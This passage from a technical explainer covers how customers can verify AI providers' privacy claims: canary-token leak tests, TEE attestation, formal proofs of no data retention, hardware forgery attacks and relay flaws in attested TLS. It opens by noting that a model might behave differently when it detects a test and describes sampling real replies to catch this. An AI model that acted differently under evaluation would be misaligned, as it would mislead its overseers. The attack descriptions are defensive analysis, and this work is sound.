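Schnabl and colleagues answer the objection that everyone must trust the maker of the TEE. They say the parties can repeat the audit on several makers' hardware, and each verifier can choose which attestations to believe. They concede that this makes the secrets less safe, because a single broken TEE can leak the weights and the questions. If each of three technologies had, say, an independent 2% chance of being broken, and the hospital required all three to agree, the chance that an attacker could forge the result would be $0.02^3$, or 0.0008%. But the chance of a leak would rise from 2% to $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9%. Repeating the audit is therefore most attractive for open models and public tests, which have no secrets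 to leak.

No choice of hardware helps if a model behaves differently under test, but the inference protocol partly does, because each signed reply records what the model did in real use. The hospital and other customers could give an auditor a random sample of their signed prompts and replies, which the auditor could score and compare with the test result. Patients' details might have to be removed first, but an edited record would no longer match its signature, so the auditor would need access to some originals. A large difference between the sample's score and the test result would suggest that the test was unrepresentative or that the model had detected it.

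## Checking a commercial AI provider's promises about customer data

An auditor who scores real prompts and replies needs copies of them, but many customers want their AI provider to keep none. Providers offer these customers zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and replies after processing a request. In November 2026, researchers published a way to test these promises without access to the providers' machines. Using it, they found several providers leaking or reading data that customers had marked as ZDR.

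### The failures of November 2026

Moore (2026) presented the results for Dragos, an industrial security company, in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. From July to November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and login credentials that appeared nowhere else, including keys to empty AWS accounts. Security researchers call such bait canary tokens. When somebody opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt had leaked.

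The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes three kinds of leak.

| What Dragos observed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers used keys from prompts sent to three hosting companies | Intruders had copied prompts, including some marked ZDR | Whether the companies had stored those prompts themselves |
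| Sellers on a marketplace for cheap AI inference tried passwords from prompts | The sellers could read their customers' prompts | How many other sellers do the same |
| A Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection" | The lab's systems extracted links from prompts | Whether the lab kept the rest of each prompt |

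In the largest breach, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived. A provider can therefore keep a promise to store nothing and still lose its customers' data. None of the three companies knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. All three were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

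One incident is direct evidence that a prompt was stored. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, somebody posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have read a saved copy of the prompt.

Dragos did not name the Chinese lab. The Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) summarises a statement that the Chinese AI company MiniMax made on 24 November in response to OpenRouter's findings. MiniMax said its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from requests marked ZDR (zero data retention). It said it found no other disclosure of prompts or replies to third parties in the requests it examined. It also said it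 had deleted the saved links and turned off the mechanism on the routes it identified.

OpenRouter had been passing customers' requests to some of these providers. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. It withdrew the status from some endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

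OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continuously. These tests can show that a provider leaks data, but they are much less useful for showing that it doesn't, because a canary reveals a leak only if somebody uses it. Suppose a thief copies every prompt but tries only one key in a hundred. If Dragos plants 200 keys, the chance that the thief tries none of them is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Canaries cannot expose a provider that stores prompts but never uses the links or keys in them, however many are planted.

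### What a contract leaves unknown

OpenRouter customers can turn on a zero data retention (ZDR) setting. According to OpenRouter, the setting sends requests only to endpoints with a ZDR policy and doesn't apply to optional tools such as web search. The setting therefore selects providers by what they have promised and doesn't affect what their software does with the prompt.

A contract has the same limitation. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of Notion, a maker of note and document software, which disclosed that Fireworks AI had retained data despite a contractual commitment to zero data retention (ZDR). The contract may have given Notion a claim against Fireworks, but Notion could not tell from it whether the servers were saving prompts. A customer has to learn of a breach from another source, such as the provider, an investigator or someone who has stolen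 the data.

The customer may not have a contract with everyone who handles the prompt. Dragos found a routing company that quietly forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace where sellers were logging requests. The routing company has since told Dragos it stopped.

Zero data retention (ZDR) policies can also have exceptions. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* states that the company keeps images flagged as potential child sexual abuse material, even for ZDR customers, because the law requires it to report such material. A customer who wants technical evidence of ZDR must first establish which data the provider may keep, then check whether the software keeps only that data.

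### One request to Cohere's encrypted vault

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, introduced Model Vault Encrypted in September 2026. It runs Cohere's models in a TEE and gives customers a program, the proxy, that checks the TEE before sending it any data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the process. If the hospital used the service to summarise a patient's notes, the request would go as follows:

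1. When the vault starts, the hardware measures the firmware, kernel, model-serving software and GPU state. Software inside the vault generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in the quote's free field.
2. A doctor submits the notes. The proxy, which runs on the hospital's own network, holds them back and asks the vault for its public key and evidence.
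3. The proxy checks the evidence itself or accepts Intel's signed result, depending on the vault's processor. It also checks that the public key is the one in the evidence.
4. If every check succeeds, the proxy encrypts the notes with that public key and sends them. Cohere's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, forwards them without being able to read them.
5. The vault decrypts the notes, runs the model and encrypts the summary. The proxy decrypts the summary for the doctor.

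In step 3, Cohere uses the background-check model for AMD processors and the passport model for Intel.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who appraises the processor's evidence | The hospital's proxy, using AMD's certificates | Intel Trust Authority, Intel's appraisal service |
| Who appraises the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's service, whose signed verdict the proxy checks | Intel Trust Authority |
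| What makes the evidence fresh | The proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the key | Intel's token is valid for only a few minutes |
| How the proxy knows which policy applied | It downloads the policy and applies it | The token contains the policy's name and hash |

Cohere builds the vault's software image, calculates the expected measurements and publishes them as a policy in a public repository called Integritee. On AMD, the proxy installs a policy only if it has a valid signature from Sigstore, a service for signing software releases. The signature links the policy to Integritee's release process and to an entry in the Rekor log. On Intel, Cohere's policy is also registered with Intel.

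The signature shows that a policy came through Cohere's release process, but not that the software it approves is harmless. Cohere answers that customers don't have to take its word, because the code is open source and anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurements. This is a good answer if somebody competent does so. If Cohere released a version that saved prompts, the proxy would accept the new policy like any other. The log would preserve evidence of the release, but the hospital would already have sent its notes. A cautious hospital could approve each policy itself, after an auditor it trusted had rebuilt and read the code. It would also want the auditor to examine the proxy, because Cohere wrote that too.

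Intel also lets customers check its own service by submitting a token and receiving SGX quotes, which show that the programs that issued the token were running unmodified. This protects against a dishonest operator of the service, but the customer still relies on Intel's hardware.

The hardware takes its measurements at startup, and a new nonce or token does not update them. Cohere's claim that the attestation result reflects the vault's current state is therefore too strong.

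### Apple's servers and Anthropic's design

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. Apple publishes the software image for each production release and records its measurement in a transparency log. The customer's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements are in the log. Researchers can inspect the images and run them in a virtual environment on a Mac, though Apple has published source code for only some components.

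Private Cloud Compute and Cohere's vault both let outsiders compare the running software with a public release, but they differ in how many companies the customer has to trust. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and operates the servers. With Cohere's vault, AMD or Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware, so Cohere could not forge a quote by itself. Apple's arrangement is easier for ordinary users because their devices perform the checks automatically, whereas a Cohere customer has to install and run the proxy. In December 2026, Kang still listed Private Cloud Compute among services that use protected hardware.

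Anthropic's 2025 white paper on confidential inference proposed keeping prompts encrypted until they reach a trusted virtual machine, and suggested that similar protection could prevent theft of the company's model weights. The paper describes a design rather than a product that customers can check. In December 2026, Kang named Anthropic and OpenAI among the providers that state a zero-data-retention policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference.

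### When the expected software leaks

Miller's review examines smaller companies that already sell inference in TEEs, which had serious problems in November. Phala, which runs only this kind of service, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. The TEE should have stopped the theft of prompts that Dragos detected, but the server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. An open-source developer had previously reported that production traffic at Phala passed through software left in such a mode.

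At NEAR AI, the weakness was in the software inside the TEE. The company serves its models with SGLang, which has an administrative function for updating model weights. This function can run code contained in the data it receives, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests reach SGLang's administrative functions. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both flaws to run malicious code.

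NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that an intruder could have observed requests on the affected server on 8 November, including requests in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users from an internal system. NEAR AI has since fixed the vulnerability and replaced the affected credentials.

Attestation gave customers no warning, because the flaw was in the software that NEAR AI had published and intended to run. Publishing that software did help outsiders find part of the problem. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of the service's software images since July. It noted in August that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected those functions from outside access. But teemoon missed both the function that could run code and the flaw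 in the proxy. According to Miller, the software underlying NEAR AI's and Phala's services had one professional audit, in 2025, and the rest of the software had none.

Even a secure program can be part of an insecure service. Venice, a company that resells private inference, encrypts a customer's prompt so that only the TEE can read it. But the key for encrypting the reply is sent outside the encrypted prompt, in a part of the request that Venice's server rewrites. Somebody who controlled that server could substitute their own key and read the reply. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this problem. Cohere's vault uses the Oblivious HTTP protocol, which derives the reply's key from the encrypted request, so a server in the middle cannot replace the key in this way.

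More generally, Kang explains that a program can return the correct answer and also write the prompt to a log that the machine's operator can read. Its measurement will be correct every time, because the code that writes the log is part of the measured program. Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based inference systems and identified nine recurring types of failure. For example, verification could succeed with the wrong model, with generation settings that nobody had checked, or without evidence that the processor and GPU had worked on the same request.

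### Proving that a program cannot retain data

A certifier could read the program and sign a statement that it keeps no data. Kang wants a mathematical proof instead, because a human auditor can easily miss an unusual path through the code. The project, Confine, includes two systems that prove different things about different programs.

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A new service designed for verification | An executable compiled from unmodified llama2.c |
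| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout |
| What the proof establishes | A successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through that customer's encrypted channel | The program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe |

Verity's first property addresses the danger that one customer's data could affect another customer's reply. While a language model generates a reply, it stores intermediate results in a block of memory called the key-value cache. In Kang's example, Alice sends a medical record, and Bob's request then reuses the same memory. If the program reads an entry left over from Alice's request, her record could affect Bob's reply. Ordinary memory checks can miss this because the program is allowed to use that memory, so every access could still be valid.

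Let $q$ be Bob's request, $M$ the approved model, and $s$ and $s'$ any two possible contents of the memory beforehand. Ignoring failures, the property can be written as

$$\mathrm{reply}(q, M, s) = \mathrm{reply}(q, M, s').$$

If Alice's leftover data could change Bob's reply, the two sides would differ for some $s$ and $s'$. The proof has to rule this out for all possible contents, whereas a test can try only a few. Verity also verifies controls on how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

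Bastion starts from an existing program, llama2.c, a small C program that is popular with people learning how language models work and was not designed for verification. Kang and the company Intrinsic Technologies prove the file and output restrictions for the compiled executable, so the hospital doesn't have to trust that a compiler preserved a property of the source code. McCann gets a similar guarantee from a WebAssembly program's list of imports, but Bastion needs a proof about one particular executable. Bastion is also closer than McCann's certificate to Necula's original idea of proving things about machine code.

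Bastion's proof shows that llama2.c sends its output only into the designated pipe, a channel from one program to another. The program that reads from the pipe could still save the reply, so establishing "zero retention" also requires a proof or an audit of that program. The stated property doesn't establish that llama2.c computes the right answer, which is one of the things Verity aims to establish.

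The proofs apply to every execution their mathematical model covers, so the hospital has to assume that the model describes the real machine accurately. The model behind Wasmtime's verified compiler rules, for example, had gone out of date. The hospital must also know that the program it is talking to is the one in the proof. The TEE provides evidence of this by signing the program's measurement and the key for the connection. Finally, the TEE has to keep the machine's operator out of the program's memory, because a proof about the program can't prevent someone else from reading that memory.

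If these premises hold, the hospital has better evidence about retention than any contract or code review. To get that evidence at present, it would have to accept a weak model such as Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, or Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Commercial providers run much larger models on programs such as SGLang, which are far more complicated than llama2.c and change often. After each change, somebody would have to confirm that the proof still applied.

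### Releasing a key only to an attested machine

With Cohere's vault, the hospital checks a machine and then encrypts one prompt for it. Owners of large files often cannot work this way, because they want to store an encrypted file in advance and let approved machines open it later. A developer, for example, might want to run its model in the insurer's data centre without letting the insurer copy the weights. Attestation-gated key release serves this purpose:

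1. The developer encrypts the weights $W$ with a secret key $k$ and gives the insurer the encrypted file $\mathrm{Enc}(k, W)$. The developer keeps $k$ in a key service, along with a policy listing the measurements it accepts.
2. The insurer starts a TEE and sends the key service a quote that contains the TEE's public key $p$.
3. The key service appraises the quote under its policy.
4. If the quote passes, the service returns $\mathrm{Enc}(p, k)$. Only the TEE has the private key that matches $p$, so only the TEE can recover $k$ and decrypt the weights.

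The hospital could protect an archive of patient records in the same way, by limiting the policy to the measurement of a program with a proof like Bastion's. No other program would receive the key. This is more useful than checking a program after it has handled the records, because a program that fails the check never reads them.

The Weight Custody Manifest, a design from September 2026, applies attestation-gated release to model weights. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of quotes from real hardware. Such a demonstration can show whether the software makes the right decision about a given piece of evidence, but not whether it handles a real processor's quotes and certificates correctly or whether the weights stay secret on a real machine.

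Whoever controls the key service's policy can release the weights. If an administrator adds the measurement of a program that copies files, the service will send that program the key and every signature will be valid. The developer should therefore require two people to approve a change to the policy and record each change in a log that the administrator cannot edit.

The developer also cannot take a key back. If it discovers a flaw in the approved software, it can remove the measurement from the policy and refuse later requests, but a machine that has already received $k$ can go on using the weights until it deletes them or shuts down. An intruder who has copied the weights out of the machine can keep them indefinitely, and so can one who gets the key because the key service accepted a single forged quote.

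## Forged and relayed hardware evidence

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that anyone who can open up a suitable server can make such forgeries. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. A separate weakness, published in March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, can be exploited with genuine evidence. The hospital receives that evidence from the insurer's server, but the connection that carries the patient's record ends at a different machine.

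### What a valid quote shows after TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that an attack of the same name extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines. In some cases these included the attestation keys of fully updated machines with trusted status. Anyone who copies an attestation key, the private key that signs quotes, can write any measurement into a quote and sign it on an ordinary computer with no TEE running.

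Most of the hospital's usual checks cannot expose such a quote:

| What the hospital checks | Does it expose a quote signed with a stolen key? |
|---|---|
| Signature and manufacturer's certificate | No, because the key is genuine |
| Nonce | No, because the forger can sign a new one |
| Measurement | No, because the forger can copy the approved value |
| Update status | No, because the key can come from a fully updated machine |
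| Whether the chip belongs to the insurer | Yes, unless the key came from one of the insurer's chips |

A valid quote still proves that the signer had a key the manufacturer certified for some genuine chip. To conclude that the chip itself signed the quote, the hospital must now also assume that nobody with physical access has attacked the chip.

The attack also affects AI services that run on NVIDIA GPUs. The researchers told SecurityWeek that it breaks GPU attestation because NVIDIA's GPU protection uses the processor's protected virtual machine as its trust anchor. A GPU can sign valid evidence about itself, but the hospital relies on the processor's quote to know that protected software controls the GPU. KNOX and PAL\*M both depend on this combination of GPU evidence and processor quote.

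The consequences differ somewhat between manufacturers. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel's SGX and TDX keep the attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on an AMD machine, even with an additional AMD protection switched on. Such a machine could produce a genuine quote while an intruder had copies of the secrets inside it. According to the same report, there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

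A newer attack produces false evidence without stealing the attestation key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes work by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. The attacker must already control the server's software, and needs brief physical access and equipment that costs less than $200. On an up-to-date Intel TDX machine, the researchers changed the stored launch measurement so that a virtual machine controlled by an attacker could pass as a trusted one. Revoking stolen keys would not help, because the genuine machine signs the false measurement with its own key.

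A verifier that accepts any genuine chip is especially exposed. Suppose there are 100,000 chips of the right model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody extracts its key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{100{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

An attacker with one stolen key can impersonate the insurer's server, even if the insurer guards its own machines well. If the hospital accepts only the insurer's 12 chips, the chance of this falls to about 0.012%. The figures are illustrative, but this reduction in risk is why the main defences concern which chip signed a quote and who physically controls that chip.

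### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a fault to repair. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also kept its earlier exclusion of such attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025).

The exclusion has an engineering reason. Current server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. This is fast, but it reveals when data repeats, and a proper fix requires new hardware. Intel's older SGX for consumer computers varied the ciphertext with every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The Hacker News notes that server designs also omit a check that memory holds the latest value written to it,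 because they protect so much memory. Software can reduce the risk from TEE.fail, but probably with considerable drawbacks.

The exclusion also makes sense for the customer cloud companies usually have in mind. A business that rents a server from a large provider worries mainly about other customers, remote intruders and administrators who log in from their desks. To attack the hardware, someone would have to enter a guarded data centre and open the right server, probably in view of cameras.

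The hospital, by contrast, wants evidence that the insurer is keeping its promise, but the insurer owns the building, employs the guards and can open the server whenever it likes. The manufacturer's guarantee therefore excludes attacks that the insurer is well placed to carry out.

The exclusion can also leave a gap in an automated policy. CVE identifiers come from a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and software often uses them to decide which machines need repair. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists TEE.fail as having no CVE identifier. If the hospital's policy rejected only machines with a known CVE, it would accept one exposed to TEE.fail.

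### Establishing who has the machine

TEE.fail and DDRop both require access to the hardware, so a hospital can defend itself by finding out who controls that access. Intel, AMD and Arm give each processor a unique identifier, the chip ID, which appears in the processor's evidence or in the manufacturer's certificate. The certificate also links the attestation key to its chip, so a forger who extracts a key from one server cannot use it to sign as a different chip.

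The simplest defence is a list of approved chip IDs, which a cloud provider could maintain for its own machines. Several proposals go further. The comparison in *TEE Anchor*, which promotes its own design, includes these:

| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | The processor signs with a key tied to that provider | It covers only AMD, and AMD intends it for cloud providers |
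| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | The owner signs a certificate containing the machine's identifier | It covers only Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider | The evidence links the TEE to a TPM that the provider has certified | A TPM quote takes 300–550 ms, and the TPM can have flaws of its own |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | They keep a shared public register of chips and locations | Each new machine needs costly checks and a majority vote |
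| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The organisation signs a certificate containing the chip ID | The verifier must trust the organisation's physical security |

Proof of Cloud is the most ambitious attempt to avoid dependence on one organisation. Its members may send a witness to see a machine, or fit it with a radio tag that reveals tampering, before they add the machine's chip ID to the register. Anyone trying to add a false entry would have to get past these checks and a vote. But a hospital must get both the list of approved machines and the list of withdrawn ones from a central database.

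Ao Sakurai, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, designed TEE Anchor for organisations that want to vouch for machines by themselves. It works like this:

1. The organisation takes evidence from each of its servers, checks it against the manufacturer's root certificate and reads the chip ID.
2. It signs a certificate containing the chip ID and the type of TEE, and publishes the certificate.
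3. When the hospital receives a quote, it makes the usual checks. It then verifies the organisation's certificate and compares the two chip IDs.

If the organisation sells a server or suspects an attack, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine, 36% more than the ordinary check alone, and 5.5 milliseconds with SGX. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator, because no production hardware was available.

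TEE Anchor's cryptography takes little compute because the organisation must do the harder work of keeping attackers away from its machines. The threat model assumes that attackers cannot physically reach them. If the insurer endorses its own servers, the hospital is protected from an outsider who has extracted a key from some other machine, but not from the insurer.

To protect itself from the insurer, the hospital could require the workflow to run in another company's data centre and accept only that company's endorsement. To cheat, the insurer would then need an accomplice at the data centre or a way to get in unnoticed. The hospital would still be trusting an organisation, but one with less to gain from cheating. The hospital could also inspect the data centre's access records and locks, which is easier than inspecting every program the insurer runs.

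An endorsement also goes out of date if somebody moves a machine and forgets to withdraw its certificate. Before the organisation bought a server, an attacker could have copied its key. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant platform information at installation, if the hardware permits, and otherwise leaves supply-chain security to the organisation.

### Genuine evidence on the wrong connection

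Evidence from even a perfectly guarded server can mislead. When the hospital opens a TLS connection, the two ends first agree on a shared secret. They derive keys from it to protect the rest of the opening exchange, called the handshake, and then further keys to encrypt the application's data. Attested TLS adds a quote to this process, and the quote's free field contains a value that is supposed to tie it to the connection.

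If that value is not specific enough to the connection, an attacker's machine could present evidence obtained from the insurer's real server. The hospital would find the correct measurement, a new nonce and a valid signature, but it would encrypt the patient's record with keys the attacker holds. Gu and colleagues point out that the attacker can then forward the request to the real server and return the real answer. The hospital gets the correct decision on the scan and has no reason to suspect that anyone else has read the record.

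A TLS client normally detects impersonation by checking the server's certificate. But an attested service is meant to protect customers even if an attacker has obtained the certificate's private key or controls part of the operator's network. The customer then depends on the attestation evidence being tied to the connection.

### What the ProVerif analysis covered

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, to examine seven ways of making this link. ProVerif assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable and that the attacker controls the network, then searches for a sequence of messages that violates a stated property. The researchers tested three increasingly strong properties: that the evidence is tied to the shared secret, to the key that protects the client's side of the handshake, and to the key for the client's application data. The last property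 matters most to the hospital because that key encrypts the patient's record.

| What the free field contains | Tied to the shared secret | Tied to the handshake key | Tied to the data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| A separate attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| The server's public key | No | No | No |
| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | No | No | No |
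| An early exporter, a value derived during the handshake, alone or in either of two combinations | Yes | No | No |
| Sardar and colleagues' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

Sardar (2026) first announced, in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list, that every method failed even the first property. According to the August draft, three of the seven methods achieve that property, but all seven still fail the third.

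The analysis covers evidence sent during a TLS 1.3 handshake in which the two sides create a new shared secret and only the server proves its identity. It doesn't cover handshakes that reuse a secret from an earlier connection. The model also assumes that developers have fixed a related problem, called diversion, in which a connection ends at a TEE running identical software on a different machine.

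ProVerif finds faults in a protocol's design, and Sardar and colleagues took no data from any live system. Their result therefore shows that the designs do not guarantee what customers would expect, but it does not show that anyone has stolen data this way.

### What an attacker would need

Published descriptions differ on how hard the weakness is to exploit. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's vulnerability entry, covers the weakness in Cocos AI, an open-source system for confidential AI. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS private key, which could require physical access or an attack on the processor. Sardar and colleagues emphasise that relays can succeed without physical access.

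The difference between forged and relayed evidence depends partly on the design. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the free field contains only a nonce, the description of the attack mentions no stolen key. If it contains the server's public key, the protection fails when somebody other than the attested program has the matching private key. This could happen if an operator supplied the key from outside or a software flaw leaked it.

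Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but objects to headlines claiming that confidential computing is broken. It argues that developers need to replace one way of linking evidence to a connection, and recommends attesting a machine before giving it any secrets. Anjuna has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a product that it says already works this way. Its distinction between the flaw and the headlines is still sound, because a relay doesn't let an attacker read the insurer's protected memory or forge a quote.

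Sakurai also takes a narrower view than Sardar and colleagues. Sakurai argues that when a design links the evidence to the server's certificate, a relay needs a stolen private key, and that stealing it would require a physical attack. This argument leaves out flaws in the server's own software, an omission that is hard to accept after the NEAR AI breach, which required no physical access.

The severity of the vulnerability is uncertain. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) scores it 7.5 out of 10, or high, although the underlying ratings describe an attack that needs local access and is complex to carry out. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records a second set of ratings, from 10 April, which differ only in treating the damage as confined to the vulnerable component. Under the standard formula, that change lowers the score to 6.3, or medium. The first assessment seems more apt for a hospital sending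 patient records, because the damage extends to data the hospital thought it was sending somewhere else.

Sardar and colleagues compare their score of 7.5 with lower scores for several hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison is weak evidence because it leaves out TEE.fail. The manufacturers ruled that attack out of scope, so it has no score.

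### How the vendors replied

Sardar and colleagues reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025. Their August draft names these systems and records the replies:

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Its developers described the weakness publicly on 27 February 2026 and issued an advisory on 23 March, with a severity of 7.8 |
| Two software libraries from Privasys | The company acknowledged on 9 and 10 July that the vulnerability applied to them |
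| A demonstration adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | The project declared it vulnerable on 17 July and archived it on 22 July |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | The company issued an advisory on 29 July, with a severity of 7.4 |
| Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp | The timeline records no acknowledgement |

According to Sardar, the developers of Cocos AI set out short-term and longer-term plans for fixes. No patch existed when the CVE appeared. NVD suggested keeping firmware up to date, checking every field of the attestation report and having both ends authenticate with certificates, but warned that these measures would only reduce the risk.

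Meta's system uses only the client's TLS nonce to link its evidence to the connection. Trail of Bits had thoroughly reviewed the system's security before Sardar and colleagues analysed it, but had not found the relay weakness. Its reviewers did not use formal methods such as ProVerif. A hospital that reads "independently audited" in a vendor's brochure should therefore ask whether anyone has analysed the protocol itself.

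Sardar and colleagues warn against treating the named vendors as less secure than their competitors, because outsiders cannot easily examine closed products. They were also reporting 11 more vulnerabilities in attestation during the handshake, with preliminary scores from 6.3 to 9.8.

### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend waiting until the handshake has finished. At that point both ends can compute an exporter, a value derived from the secrets of that particular connection. If the server puts the exporter $e$ and the hospital's nonce $n$ in the quote, then in simplified form the quote is

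$$Q = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{TEE}},\ m \,\|\, H(e \,\|\, n)),$$

where $m$ is the measurement. A machine between the hospital and the insurer has one connection with each, and the two connections have different exporters. A quote that the insurer's server signed for its own connection will therefore fail the hospital's check. The hospital must not send the patient's record until that check has succeeded.

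Attestation after the handshake also lets the hospital get new evidence while a connection is in use, which it may want because a connection can stay open for hours. Software that attests only during the handshake needs a second mechanism to do this. Sardar and colleagues conclude that the second mechanism is enough by itself and that attesting during the handshake adds unnecessary complexity.

They say they believe this approach can tie evidence to the data key, a weaker claim than their proof that the existing methods cannot. Their draft reports no timings. Sardar is also an author of the leading proposal for attestation after the handshake. This doesn't undermine the ProVerif results, which other people have reproduced, but it is a reason to have the replacement analysed independently.

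### TLSLatch and PRA-TLS

Gu and colleagues designed TLSLatch for the many organisations that would rather not change their applications or TLS libraries. For each new connection, the server creates a temporary private number and sends the hospital a matching public value, called a key share. TLSLatch puts a hash of that key share in the quote. A small program on the hospital's computer lets the handshake begin but holds back the patient's record until it has checked that the quote matches the key share in its own connection. Afterwards, data travels over the ordinary TLS connection with no further processing.

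Gu and colleagues tested it on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor that protects whole virtual machines, using clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. A one-kilobyte request took 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds longer than with plain TLS. Sending 64 megabytes took only 0.4% to 4.6% longer, because the check happens once per connection.

The slowdown is greater on a busy server, which needs about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each hardware report. With 64 simultaneous clients, TLSLatch handled about 271 new connections a second, compared with roughly 3,100 for plain TLS. A faster version that checks connections in batches handled about 2,900, but it checks them several seconds after the data has left. That is acceptable if the customer only wants to detect problems. The hospital wants to stop the record from reaching the wrong machine, so it needs the slower version.

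TLSLatch assumes that the server's kernel and TLS software keep the temporary private number secret. Someone who copied it could impersonate the server, but only for that connection. Several older designs use one long-lived key both to identify the service and to link it to the evidence, so stealing that key once compromises every later connection. The security argument for TLSLatch also requires a full handshake for every connection, so the TLS shortcuts for returning clients must be switched off.

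An SGX enclave, the protected part of a program, can receive its inputs from an ordinary application on the same machine. If that application is malicious, it can alter the inputs or misuse the results while the enclave's own attestation remains valid. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding TPM evidence about the application and the operating system, and by confirming that this evidence came from the same machine as the enclave.

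Sasaki and colleagues used the Tamarin program to prove that their protocol, PRA-TLS, resists relays of this additional evidence, but their model assumes that the TLS connection is already secure. PRA-TLS therefore does not fix CVE-2026-33697.

| Approach | What it links | Measured cost | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation after the handshake | Evidence and the finished connection | No timings in Sardar and colleagues' draft | The attested software, which holds the connection's keys |
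| TLSLatch | Evidence and the server's key share for one connection | 2.9–5.8 ms per small request | The server's kernel and TLS software |
| PRA-TLS | An enclave and the application that calls it | A median of 1,301 ms, against 2.8 ms for plain TLS | The TLS connection, the kernel and a measuring program |

A fourth approach is to protect the TLS private key better. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, recommend using SVSM, a separate and more privileged layer inside an AMD protected virtual machine. This would make it harder for a flaw in the serving program to expose the key. It would not help a design that links evidence to the connection only through a nonce.

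### The state of the standard

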